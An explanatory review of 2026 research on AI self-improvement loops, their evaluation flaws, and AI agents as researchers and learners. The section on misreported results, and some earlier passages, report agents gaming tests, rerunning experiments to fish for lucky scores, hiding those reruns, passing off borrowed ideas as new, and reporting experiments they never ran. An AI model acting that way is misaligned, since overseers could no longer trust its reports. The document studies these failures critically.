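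In one test question, the agent had to find the firm's latest signed merger with a "no-shop" clause, which stops the seller from seeking other buyers. Before learning, the agent accepted only clauses with that heading and chose the wrong deal. Afterwards, it also searched for headings such as "Exclusivity", read what each clause restricted, and found the right deal.

Zhu and colleagues report that the share of 100 held-out tasks completed without any error rose from 30% to 55% with one model and from 35% to 46% with another. Their results for each round are less tidy:

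| Tasks fully correct (%) | Start | After reading | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 30 | 33 | 48 | 55 | 43 | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 35 | 34 | 46 | 43 | 46 | 39 | 40 |

The headline figures are the best of five rounds, and the paper gives no rule for choosing them. Picking the round with the best training score would give 48% and 46%. On 100 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so much of the variation between rounds could be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement had come by the end of round 1, and neither model's score trended upward after that.

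Qwen3.8-Max, a larger and stronger model, judged every answer against detailed criteria that came with the benchmark, but no stronger model wrote the notes. Zhu and colleagues had corrected 46 of these criteria because they conflicted with the questions or the files. The corrections changed the scores only slightly.

卡皮巴拉在硅谷 describes research on ACE, another system that learns through notes. In that research, a model that rewrote its whole handbook every round gradually lost the useful details. ACE instead adds entries and makes local edits, and it improved results by 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones.

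### Speeding up the training of the next model

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, improved part of the process that trains its own underlying model. Engineers supply a program and an automatic test. Gemini models propose edits, the test scores each edited program, and the best programs become starting points for further edits. AlphaEvolve made one important matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, and 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that this cut total training time by about 1%.

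The two figures imply that the routine accounted for only about 5% of training time. A routine that runs 23% faster takes 1/1.23, or 81%, of its previous time, and this 19% reduction cut the total by 1%. Even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5% of the total, so any larger saving would have to come from other parts of the process.

DeepMind also reported that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power, and that AlphaEvolve sped up another routine common in language models by up to 32.5%. These results are unusually solid because Google measured some of them in its working systems. The savings did not make AlphaEvolve noticeably better at finding the next one, and DeepMind described the feedback from one version to the next as taking months. The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues later applied AlphaEvolve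 to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer to most of them and improved on several, which is evidence that it works on a wide range of problems but not that it improves itself.

### Where the gains level off

| System | What changed | Verifier | Main gain | Held-out tasks | Course of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Training data | Human answers | 36.6% to 72.5% | New questions of the same kind | Levelled off |
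| Self-rewarding models | Training data | The model itself | 9.9% to 20.4% from round 1 to round 3 | Yes | Still rising after 3 rounds |
| RoboCat | Training data | Network trained on human labels | Better on 4 of 4 tasks | Not in the isolated test | One round |
| SIMA 2 | Training data | Gemini | Solved tasks it had failed | New games | Improved over successive versions |
| Absolute Zero | Self-made problems | Running the code | 5.7 to 13.2 points | Yes | More gain in larger models |
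| R-Zero | Self-made problems | Majority vote | 6.5 points in mathematics | Yes | Fell after several rounds |
| SEAL | Parameters | Questions on the passage | 32.7% to 47.0% | New passages | Two rounds, with forgetting |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Harness | Coding tests | 20% to 50% | Only in follow-up tests | 80 rounds |
| AIDE² | Harness | Hidden scores | 0.703 to 0.778 | Four benchmarks | Several runs ended near 0.78 |
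| Recursa | Notes | Larger model with set criteria | 30% to 55%, 35% to 46% | Yes, best round reported | Flat after the first rounds |
| AlphaEvolve | Training software | Automatic tests | About 1% of training time | Measured in use | Months between versions |

The gains are real in every row, and several are large. A reliable verifier seems to affect how long the gains last more than whether they appear. R-Zero improved at first even though its labels were often wrong, then got worse as the labels deteriorated. The self-rewarding models are a partial exception because they had no outside verifier and were still improving when the experiment ended, but it lasted only three rounds. Comparisons between rows can only be rough because the systems used different models, tasks and budgets.

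In most of the longer runs, the gains shrink or stop. One likely reason is that a fixed verifier limits how far the system can improve. Researchers at the University of Cambridge, with collaborators at NVIDIA and Flower Labs, have developed a method for getting past this limit, which they describe in *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). Another reason is that each loop changes only one part of a system. Better notes or a better harness can improve a language model's results, but the model's own limits remain.

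Some experiments had not levelled off when they ended. *MM-Zero* (2026) describes a system that learns to reason about images without outside data. Its average score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and two more rounds raised average accuracy to 56.6%. AIDE² accepted its last rewrite at step 85 of 99, so more steps might have produced another. Many self-improvement loops improve for the first few rounds, so longer runs of both systems would help show whether their gains continue.

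Better starting models also increase the gains. In Absolute Zero, coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Starting skill also mattered. In mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in code began 3.6 points behind its general counterpart and finished 0.7 points ahead. A loop that levels off with today's models may therefore go further with later ones. In these experiments, however, the loops did not produce the larger models, which people supplied.

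## How well self-improvement papers test their claims

Most self-improvement experiments measure whether a system got better, but far fewer measure whether it got better at improving itself, as recursive self-improvement requires. To find out how often researchers test for this, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) recorded which experiments each of 114 studies reported.

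They distinguish five claims that a paper can make about a self-improvement loop.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the original one | Scores on held-out tasks, from a grader that doesn't share the loop's errors | A higher score on the tasks that guided the loop |
| Accumulation | Gains build up over the rounds | An independent score for each round | One independent test at the end |
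| Repeatability | The loop works again if restarted | Two or more complete reruns, each independently tested | Several tests of one finished system |
| Better improver | A later improver achieves more than an earlier one | A swap test | A better final system |
| Compounding | The improver's advantage keeps growing | Repeated swap tests, with the total cost | A few rounds of accelerating scores |

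A paper can justify one of these claims without justifying the others. For example, a loop can produce a better product, accumulate gains and do so every time even if its improver never changes. Many useful systems work this way, but Good's argument for ever-better machines needs something like compounding.

### The census

Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched the preprint site arXiv on 17 October 2026 for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants in titles and abstracts. They found 173 records, 153 of them from 2026. After they removed surveys, theory papers and others that did not run and evaluate a self-improvement loop, 114 studies remained. Of these, 90 describe their own system as recursively self-improving.

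An AI assistant proposed the first set of codes. A person then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers, and a third reader settled the disagreements. One of the 30 later turned out to be ineligible.

| What the studies reported | The 90 studies | Human-coded sample of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on tasks unused for selection | 60% | 41% |
| Independent scores across rounds | 43% | 45% |
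| Two or more independently tested reruns | 22% | 14% |
| A baseline with the same budget | 37% | 34% |
| A control with random or no feedback | 19% | 28% |
| Stated scope broader than the tests | 30% | 55% |

Seven of the 29 studies in the sample mention recursion only as a motivation. Of the other 22, ten tested on tasks that had not been used for selection, and three tested two or more reruns.

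The human-coded figures are more trustworthy where the columns differ. The assistant and the human coder disagreed on 177 of 900 codes, and the third reader sided with the human on 174 of them. The assistant tended to overstate how much independent testing the studies included. But 29 studies is a small sample, and the 95% interval around its 41% figure runs from 26% to 59%. In both columns, reruns are much rarer than held-out tests.

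Of the 90 studies, 26 claim a better improver. Twenty-three of these report some related comparison, but only four ran a swap test with matched budgets. This count is more reliable than most of the census because a separate coder checked every such comparison without seeing the earlier codes.

A claim may still be true when a paper reports no control for it, and researchers may have rerun a loop without reporting it. Complete reruns are also expensive when each one involves training models.

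Searching by label also misses similar work that goes by another name. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore applied the same criteria to 20 well-known works that another survey had picked out, including STaR and AlphaEvolve. Nine tested on tasks that were not used for selection, and five tested reruns. Eight claimed a better improver, and one of those ran a swap test. The 20 works are not a representative sample, but they suggest that the gaps also occur in papers that don't use the label.

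Surveys that used other methods reached similar conclusions. *AI4AI Survey* (2026) reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that evidence for persistent and compounding gains "remains limited" and that people still largely decide the goals and what counts as progress. Chen and colleagues, a different team, also found few systems that change their own measure of success. In the census, 14 of the 90 systems changed their own evaluator, 8 of them without a fixed outside reference. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of 45 systems improved against a machine-checkable target, and the census figure for such tasks is 72%.

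This agreement is weaker evidence than independent confirmation would be, because the surveys draw on overlapping literature and Chen, Zhu and Zheng took several of their criteria from earlier surveys.

### How a useless loop can appear to work

Suppose a loop proposes 99 useless changes to a system, tests each version on the same tasks, and keeps any version that beats the best score so far. Because the scores contain random error, some of the changes will look like improvements.

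The first change beats the original half the time. The loop keeps the second change only if its score is the best of three, which has a probability of 1/3, and so on. On average, the number of changes it keeps is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

The final score is the highest of 100 random draws. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, it is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the true value.

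To convert this to benchmark points, suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and the system solves each with probability 0.5. The standard deviation of a score is then √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. The reported score rises from 50% to about 62.5%, even though no version is better than the original. With 1,000 useless changes, the loop keeps about 6.5 of them and the apparent gain is about 16 points. The expected gain on new tasks is zero in both cases.

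Real loops do not fit these assumptions exactly. Versions that share most of their code tend to fail on the same tasks, so their errors are less independent. If every version failed on exactly the same tasks, the loop would keep no useless changes. Even so, the calculation shows that a count of accepted changes proves little. AIDE² kept seven of its 99 rewrites, and under these assumptions a loop that made only useless changes would keep at least seven about one time in nine. The case for AIDE² therefore depends on its held-out results.

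The effect also appears in real data. In Athanor, a system that automates the later stages of model training, researchers retested 23 of the best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. If luck had played no part in the selection, this would have been true of about half.

Researchers can guard against this by testing the final system on held-out tasks. They can also run the loop with shuffled feedback to measure the gain from selection alone, or accept a change only if the improvement is larger than chance would explain. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a rule of this last kind, called REUSE, which cut the share of false acceptances from as much as 20.7% to zero in their own experiments.

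Self-improving systems often gain less on held-out problems than on the problems that guided their improvement. The Mendel Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents, raised accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 problems that guided its search. The same agent gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks. It may have been selected partly because it scored well by luck, and it may also have become specialised in the first kind of problem. In a self-improvement loop for reading electrocardiograms, the error rate on the guiding data fell from about 40% to 21% over three rounds, while successive gains on outside benchmarks were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points.

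Of the 114 studies, 24 reported gains that carried over only partly or not at all. The true number could be higher because most studies do not publish the pairs of scores needed to check.

A single run can also mislead. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports three runs of a method that trains a model on its own majority answers, all scored on the same 175 problems. In the first run, the model learned to solve 20 problems and lost the ability to solve 11, a net gain of 9. In the second it gained 19 and lost 29, and in the third it gained 18 and lost 24, so the model solved fewer problems after training in both.

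### Graders that share the judge's mistakes

Held-out tasks offer little protection if the auditor, meaning whoever or whatever grades them, makes the same mistakes as the loop's own judge. Let b be the number of points by which the judge overrates a system, and let λ be the share of that bias that the auditor has too. On average, the auditor overstates the true gain by

λ·(b at the end − b at the start).

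Suppose the judge favours long answers and therefore overrates the original system by 2 points. The loop makes the system's answers longer, and by the end the judge overrates it by 12 points. The judge then overstates the gain by 10 points, and an auditor with half the judge's bias (λ = 0.5) overstates it by 5. Marking more new questions does not reduce the auditor's error, because the error is systematic.

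Using a judge model from another company may not be enough to test whether a model has improved. In one self-play experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, the share of answers that the model's own judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families, and a strict panel of three, also accepted many of the wrong answers.

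The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a Cambridge-led method, replaces a fixed verifier with graders that improve along with the system they grade. Its lead over a human-designed baseline on mathematical proofs depended on one grader. The system beat the baseline when the scoring panel included the system's own grader. Without that grader, it scored 4.03 against the baseline's 4.08, which is roughly level.

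Automatic tests can also have exploitable faults. In one robotics experiment, a test counted a reach as successful if the robot got within a set distance of its target, and the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance. Changes kept passing the tests, but the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. People also had to make about two repairs to the harness for every change the loop accepted.

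### A better improver or an easier start

A single run cannot show whether the improver got better, even with perfect scoring, because the system being improved also changes, and some systems are easier to improve than others.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver can raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. B might be a capable agent with a small bug that ruins every answer, while A lacks the skill. If the earlier improver works on A and the later one on B, the later improver appears better by 0.7, although the two are equally good.

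Gains can also shrink while the improver gets better, if the system it works on has little room left to improve. Tan and colleagues had six commercial models improve their own harnesses on a benchmark of command-line tasks. The average gain fell from 7.3 points in the first round to 2.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third, but by then the average score was 91.3%.

More runs of the same kind would not settle the matter if each system only ever meets its own improver. A swap test does, because it gives both improvers the same system. Write g(s, I) for the expected gain when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. The later improver's advantage is

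g(s, later) − g(s, earlier).

In the example this is 0.1 − 0.1 for A and 0.8 − 0.8 for B, so it is zero for both.

The two improvers must start from the same system, because systems with the same score can still differ, as A and B do. Chen, Zhu and Zheng excluded one study, SwarmRSI, because its later improver carried over parts of earlier solutions. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that researchers should separately report the resources used to build the later improver, which may be large even when the test budget is fair. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that the later improver should also produce a positive gain, since it could beat the earlier one just by doing less damage.

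### The swap tests that exist

The 26 studies that claim a better improver divide as follows:

| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Swap test with a matched budget | 4 |
| Swap test without a clearly matched budget | 3 |
| Changing improver against a fixed one over a whole run | 7 |
| Some other comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The seven comparisons over a whole run resemble the Darwin Gödel Machine's and test only whether it pays to let the improver change.

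Of the 23 comparisons, 22 favoured the researchers' own method. This may partly reflect which results people choose to publish.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) reports the oldest of the four matched swap tests and the only one with a mixed result. Its first improver is a short program that asks a language model for better versions of some code and returns the best one. The researchers had this program improve its own code while the language model stayed the same, and they scored each new improver by how well it improved other programs. When successive improvers started from the same code on the same held-out tasks, self-improvement helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, an open-weight model. The weaker models may have been unable to write a better improver than the human-written one.

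Two of the other tests favoured the later improver but have limited scope. Sivia compared its original and learned methods of revising a skill, starting both from the same skill. MASS compared two generations of a model as workflow designers. A single model acts as agent, evaluator and designer in MASS, and *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the results over two cycles therefore combine changes to all three roles. MASS improved scores from model judges, but scores on two benchmarks with executable tests fell from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1.

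MetaRSI provides the most detailed test. It improves a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model by generating training data, editing the harness and adjusting the parameters. A scheduler selects which of these to do next. After each complete round, another component reviews what worked and rewrites the scheduler's instructions. The Qwen model performs all these roles, and the only outside help is a verifier that reports whether an attempt succeeded.

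After one round, Tan and colleagues made two copies of the improved system. They gave one to the original improver and the other to the rewritten improver, with the same budget. The rewritten improver added an average of 7.2 points across four benchmarks, compared with 4.9 for the original. It was ahead on all four, by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

These figures are averages over five runs. Whether five is enough depends on how much the results vary between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that if the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, researchers need about 16 runs of each version to establish a 5-point difference and about 99 for a 2-point difference. With the same formula and standard deviation, MetaRSI's 2.3-point difference would take about 75 runs of each. Five would be enough if the standard deviation were about 1.3 points or less. The lead on all four benchmarks is encouraging,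 but the benchmarks share the same runs, so they are not four independent confirmations.

The rewritten improver had also learned from a round on the same system and benchmarks, so it may have become better at improving this model on these kinds of task without becoming a better improver in general. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that a successor can score higher because of accumulated experience. Testing on new kinds of task would help to distinguish this from a general gain in the ability to improve systems. Despite these limits, MetaRSI provides real but narrow evidence that a system improved its own improver.

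Tan and colleagues' evidence for compounding is weaker. Over five rounds, the total gain reached 26.2 points with the rewriting and 20.7 without it, but the gain per round fell from 7.2 to 1.4 points with rewriting and from 4.9 to 0.7 without it. The gap between the totals widened every round, but the amount it widened by fell from 2.3 points to 0.7. After the second round, the two improvers were also working on different systems, so the later comparisons are not swap tests.

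Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to the limits of a fixed model. They argue that without new information from outside, the loop can only make better use of abilities the model already has.

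## Tests of AI systems as researchers and as learners from experience

If a self-improvement loop needs new information to overcome a fixed model's limits, the system could get it by inventing a better method or learning from its own attempts. Several groups tested AI models for these abilities in 2026.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that people recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Epoch AI gave each model a strong existing method to beat, 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time and no internet access. The models had to think of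 ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

Epoch AI scored each result as a share of SDPO's gain over the existing method. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would get 15%. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Sol got 15% when the methods had similar training time and only legitimate improvements counted. A more generous reading gives Sol 35%, but its method made training much slower. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods, so even 15% overstates how much it invented.

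Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably read the SDPO paper during training. Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of SDPO, but did not acknowledge doing so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several poor results. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original, so the models had difficulty both finding a good idea and implementing one.

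### Open-ended research questions

InnovationEval gave the models a score to improve, but much research starts without one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer match the data it was meant for. An author of each paper then reviewed the agent's work as a conference submission.

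The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented GPUs. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments with very little help. Nine of 11 collaborators asked beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Both agents started with ideas much like the authors' own, then dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent found that a few signals from inside the model didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

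An automated reviewer raised many of the same objections as the experts and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they cannot tell from this whether models judge research better than they produce it, as a self-improvement loop needs them to, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

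The researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The model failed in much the same way, though it spent its whole budget in just over two days. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. Some of the lead researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

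### Choosing training data for several subjects

Choosing training data is a more routine part of AI research. *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could choose data that improved a small model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and coding at once. In each of five rounds, an agent searched Hugging Face, a public library of models and datasets, and selected examples. A largely fixed procedure fine-tuned the model on them, and the agent used the model's scores on practice questions to plan the next round. The final test used questions the agent never saw, although in four of the five subjects they came from the same benchmark as the practice questions.

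The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, raised the held-out scores of three models by an average of 2.3 points, or 9.2% in relative terms. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average by 0.6 points, and CheetahClaw with a DeepSeek model lowered it by 0.3.

The best agent's gains were narrower than its average suggests. Two of the 15 combinations of model and subject, Ministral on medicine and Ministral on coding, account for about four-fifths of the net gain. Part of the improvement in medicine came from learning to end an answer with the letter of the chosen option. Mathematics scores generally fell, a case of negative transfer.

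More rounds did not reliably help either. In seven of the nine pairings of agent and model, the best practice scores came before the last round. Each agent also kept choosing similar datasets whichever model it was training, so it seems to have adapted little to each model. Gains also varied with the harness. When the same DeepSeek model ran in all three harnesses, the gains were 4.3, 2.6 and 0.2 points, though Wang and colleagues ran each only once.

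These agents were improving other, much smaller models. Even a large gain would not have made the agents themselves better at choosing data.

### Misreported results

Both of the original InnovationEval models exaggerated their success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best result, so luck alone could raise the reported score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both also presented borrowed ideas as new. A person would therefore have to check all of the work, which would use up some of the time the agent saves.

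Other tests of agents' honesty have had mixed results. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Decoder, describes a test of nine agents on open questions from US national laboratories. The agents wrote 135 papers, of which 114 failed an integrity check, and several agents reported experiments they had not run. No paper met all the experts' requirements.

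By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresented results in their agents' final papers. Helper agents invented or distorted results five times, but the main agent, which was instructed to check their work, caught every case. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes agents that shared a preprint server and reviewed one another's work. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

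Differences between the tasks may explain some of this variation. InnovationEval required a method that beat the existing one, which gives an agent a reason to make failure look like success. The two agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could write a paper about a negative result, and both did.

### Learning a board game through practice

A system could improve by learning from its mistakes even if it invents nothing. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test in which models repeatedly play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies. They receive the rules, a card database and a map, and can write themselves notes. The test has 21 objectives, and only the last few playthroughs count towards the score, so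 models can experiment in the earlier ones.

In July 2026, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs of a card game, far below the 20 objectives an experienced player completes. The main problem was "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 fatigue per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play, and did not get better at avoiding it. The models also tried few of the available decks, even though there was no penalty for experimenting. A strategy guide helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so they had trouble both working out a good strategy and following one they were given.

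A model may reach a higher final score because it learned more or because it played better from the start. Epoch AI later separated these effects by running each model with ten playthroughs and again with two, then comparing its best score in the last two playthroughs of each run. The difference is the learning score, so a model that achieves 12 objectives with ten playthroughs and 7 with two has a learning score of 5.

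Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports learning scores around zero or negative in July. By October, several leading models scored between 2 and 3, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 5 in one setting. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 then became the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so models went from no detectable learning to nearly human levels of learning in about five months.

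The comparison with people is rough. Only 13 people completed Epoch AI's study, and they came from the benchmark makers' networks. Epoch AI measured their improvement by subtracting their score on the first two playthroughs from their score on the last two. The players knew that the first two did not count, which may have exaggerated their improvement.

A single trick can also distort the scores. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, which the best human player had also used. Finding the card was a legitimate success, but using it let Astra avoid much of the planning that the test was meant to measure, so Epoch AI banned the card.

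### Notes and lasting changes

In EBR-bench, a model carries information from one game to the next only through notes and the summaries that replace earlier text when the record of play grows too long. Its parameters don't change, so without the notes and summaries it would play its next game as a beginner.

Researchers are now comparing ways for AI systems to retain experience. *S3Gym* (2026) compares putting the full history in the prompt, keeping a summary and training the model's parameters. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) keeps the parameters fixed and compares methods that include using complete game histories and using shorter lessons drawn from them.

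Notes are easy to make, and people can copy them to other agents, but a model benefits only when it reads them. Training can make a lesson part of the model and might help with other tasks, but it risks the forgetting seen in SEAL. A model that learns a board game from notes has therefore not improved itself in the sense that Good's argument requires. But an agent could keep notes on how to do research, and those might make it better at making improvements without retraining.

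Results also depend on the software that manages the model's memory and actions. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 used a special adapter. With the test's standard harness, it scored 62.7%, as EconoTimes (2026) reported in October.

### Where agents do well

Agents have a much better record when they optimise a defined measure. Kirgis and colleagues list studies in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks.

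Two of Kirgis's co-authors, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, distinguish verifiable from open-ended work in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. When a test shows whether each change helped, an agent can try hundreds of changes without first knowing which are promising. In open-ended research, it must also decide which question to pursue, what evidence would answer it and when to start again.

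This is only part of the explanation, because InnovationEval and EBR-bench also have definite scores. Optimisation probably works best when each attempt takes few resources, random error is small and small improvements add up to a good answer. In InnovationEval, each training run took a lot of resources and gave noisy results, and adjusting the existing method would not necessarily lead to anything like SDPO. In EBR-bench, the final score does not show which of many decisions mattered.

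The distinction affects how much AI can speed up research as a whole. If AI does half of the work 100 times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the project takes 50.5% of the original time, which is almost twice as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, the project is about nine times as fast. Speed-ups inside AI companies therefore depend heavily on how much of their research has quick, reliable tests.

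### How far the results generalise

One failure to match SDPO does not show that models cannot invent training methods. SDPO is a demanding comparison because it worked, and many human ideas do not. A fairer test would give human researchers the same question and budget, and repeat the comparison with many methods. Fable 5 may also have been at a disadvantage, since Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture suggests that a model can produce a new idea in mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm it.

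The fixed budgets are probably a smaller problem. Kirgis and colleagues' main agents left much of their money unspent, and extending EBR-bench from 10 playthroughs to 18 made little difference. However, an independent audit of EBR-bench concluded that its setup for notes and summaries held the models back. The July scores may therefore understate how well models could learn with a better setup.

A single game is also limited evidence about learning on the job. Epoch AI expected that focused training could improve performance on Earthborne Rangers and similar games, so the recent gains may not extend to very different work. Progress on another game, Slay the Spire, has been just as fast. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. However, the win rate measures skill at the game, which can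 improve without any improvement in learning from practice.

There is no comparable trend for invention. Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast, but the answer was probably in the training data of the newer models they tested. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported that five models fell below the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges, in which agents had 12 hours to develop their own experiments and measures of success. Epoch AI will need a newly published method for each generation of models to track invention over time, and the task's difficulty will vary with the method it picks.

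## Measurements of faster progress inside AI companies

AI companies have evidence that outside testers usually lack. They can see how much work their staff do with AI and compare each new model with the last, including unreleased ones. Some of this evidence became public during 2026, notably from Anthropic.

People use measurements of faster progress inside AI companies to support three different claims: that AI speeds up AI research, that the speed-up is growing, and that people are no longer needed. A company that settled at twice its old pace would have a real speed-up but not a growing one, and it might depend on its researchers as much as before.

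### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the new code, up from a few per cent before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

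OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that self-improving AI could be dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). OpenAI later said that GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers several weeks in training one smaller model, which is not an estimate of the company's overall pace.

In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code might mean for research. He used a standard economic formula,

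output = C^α·N^(1−α),

where C is the amount of code, N is everything else a researcher produces (such as ideas, experiments and written work), and α is the share of time that coding took before AI. If coding took half the time and N stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The company as a whole speeds up less than its researchers do, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the overall pace depends on researchers' speed raised to the power 0.55. If computing power stayed the same, researchers working 2.8 times as fast would make overall progress about 1.8 times as fast.

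Both numbers fall if some of the extra code is padding. The table applies the same two formulas to different assumptions.

| Assumption about the new code | Useful code | Researchers' speed | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| AI uses 1.83 lines where a person would use one | 4.4× | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| After padding and low-value code, 2.5 times as much remains | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.3× |

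The figure of 1.83 is Kwa's rough central estimate from an experiment with ten developers, with a plausible range of 1.22 to 2.57. The last row follows a suggestion by Kwa's colleague Nate Rush, who thought Kwa was inferring too much from a single measure. Kwa's central guess is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as fast.

Suppose every research result needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and researchers split their day equally between the two. If coding became instant, they could spend the whole day on the other work, so they could finish at most twice as many results and would need at most twice as much code. Since they produced eight times as much code, either extra code can partly substitute for other work, or they are writing a lot of code they don't need.

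Staff give higher estimates. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with using no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

There is good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment that randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on programming tasks. Developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a follow-up, METR (2026) judged that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but that its new data were very weak evidence of how large the speedup was. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

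### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), focused on how fast the models were improving. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined internal data on benchmark results, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. They also held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it accepts free use of their models.

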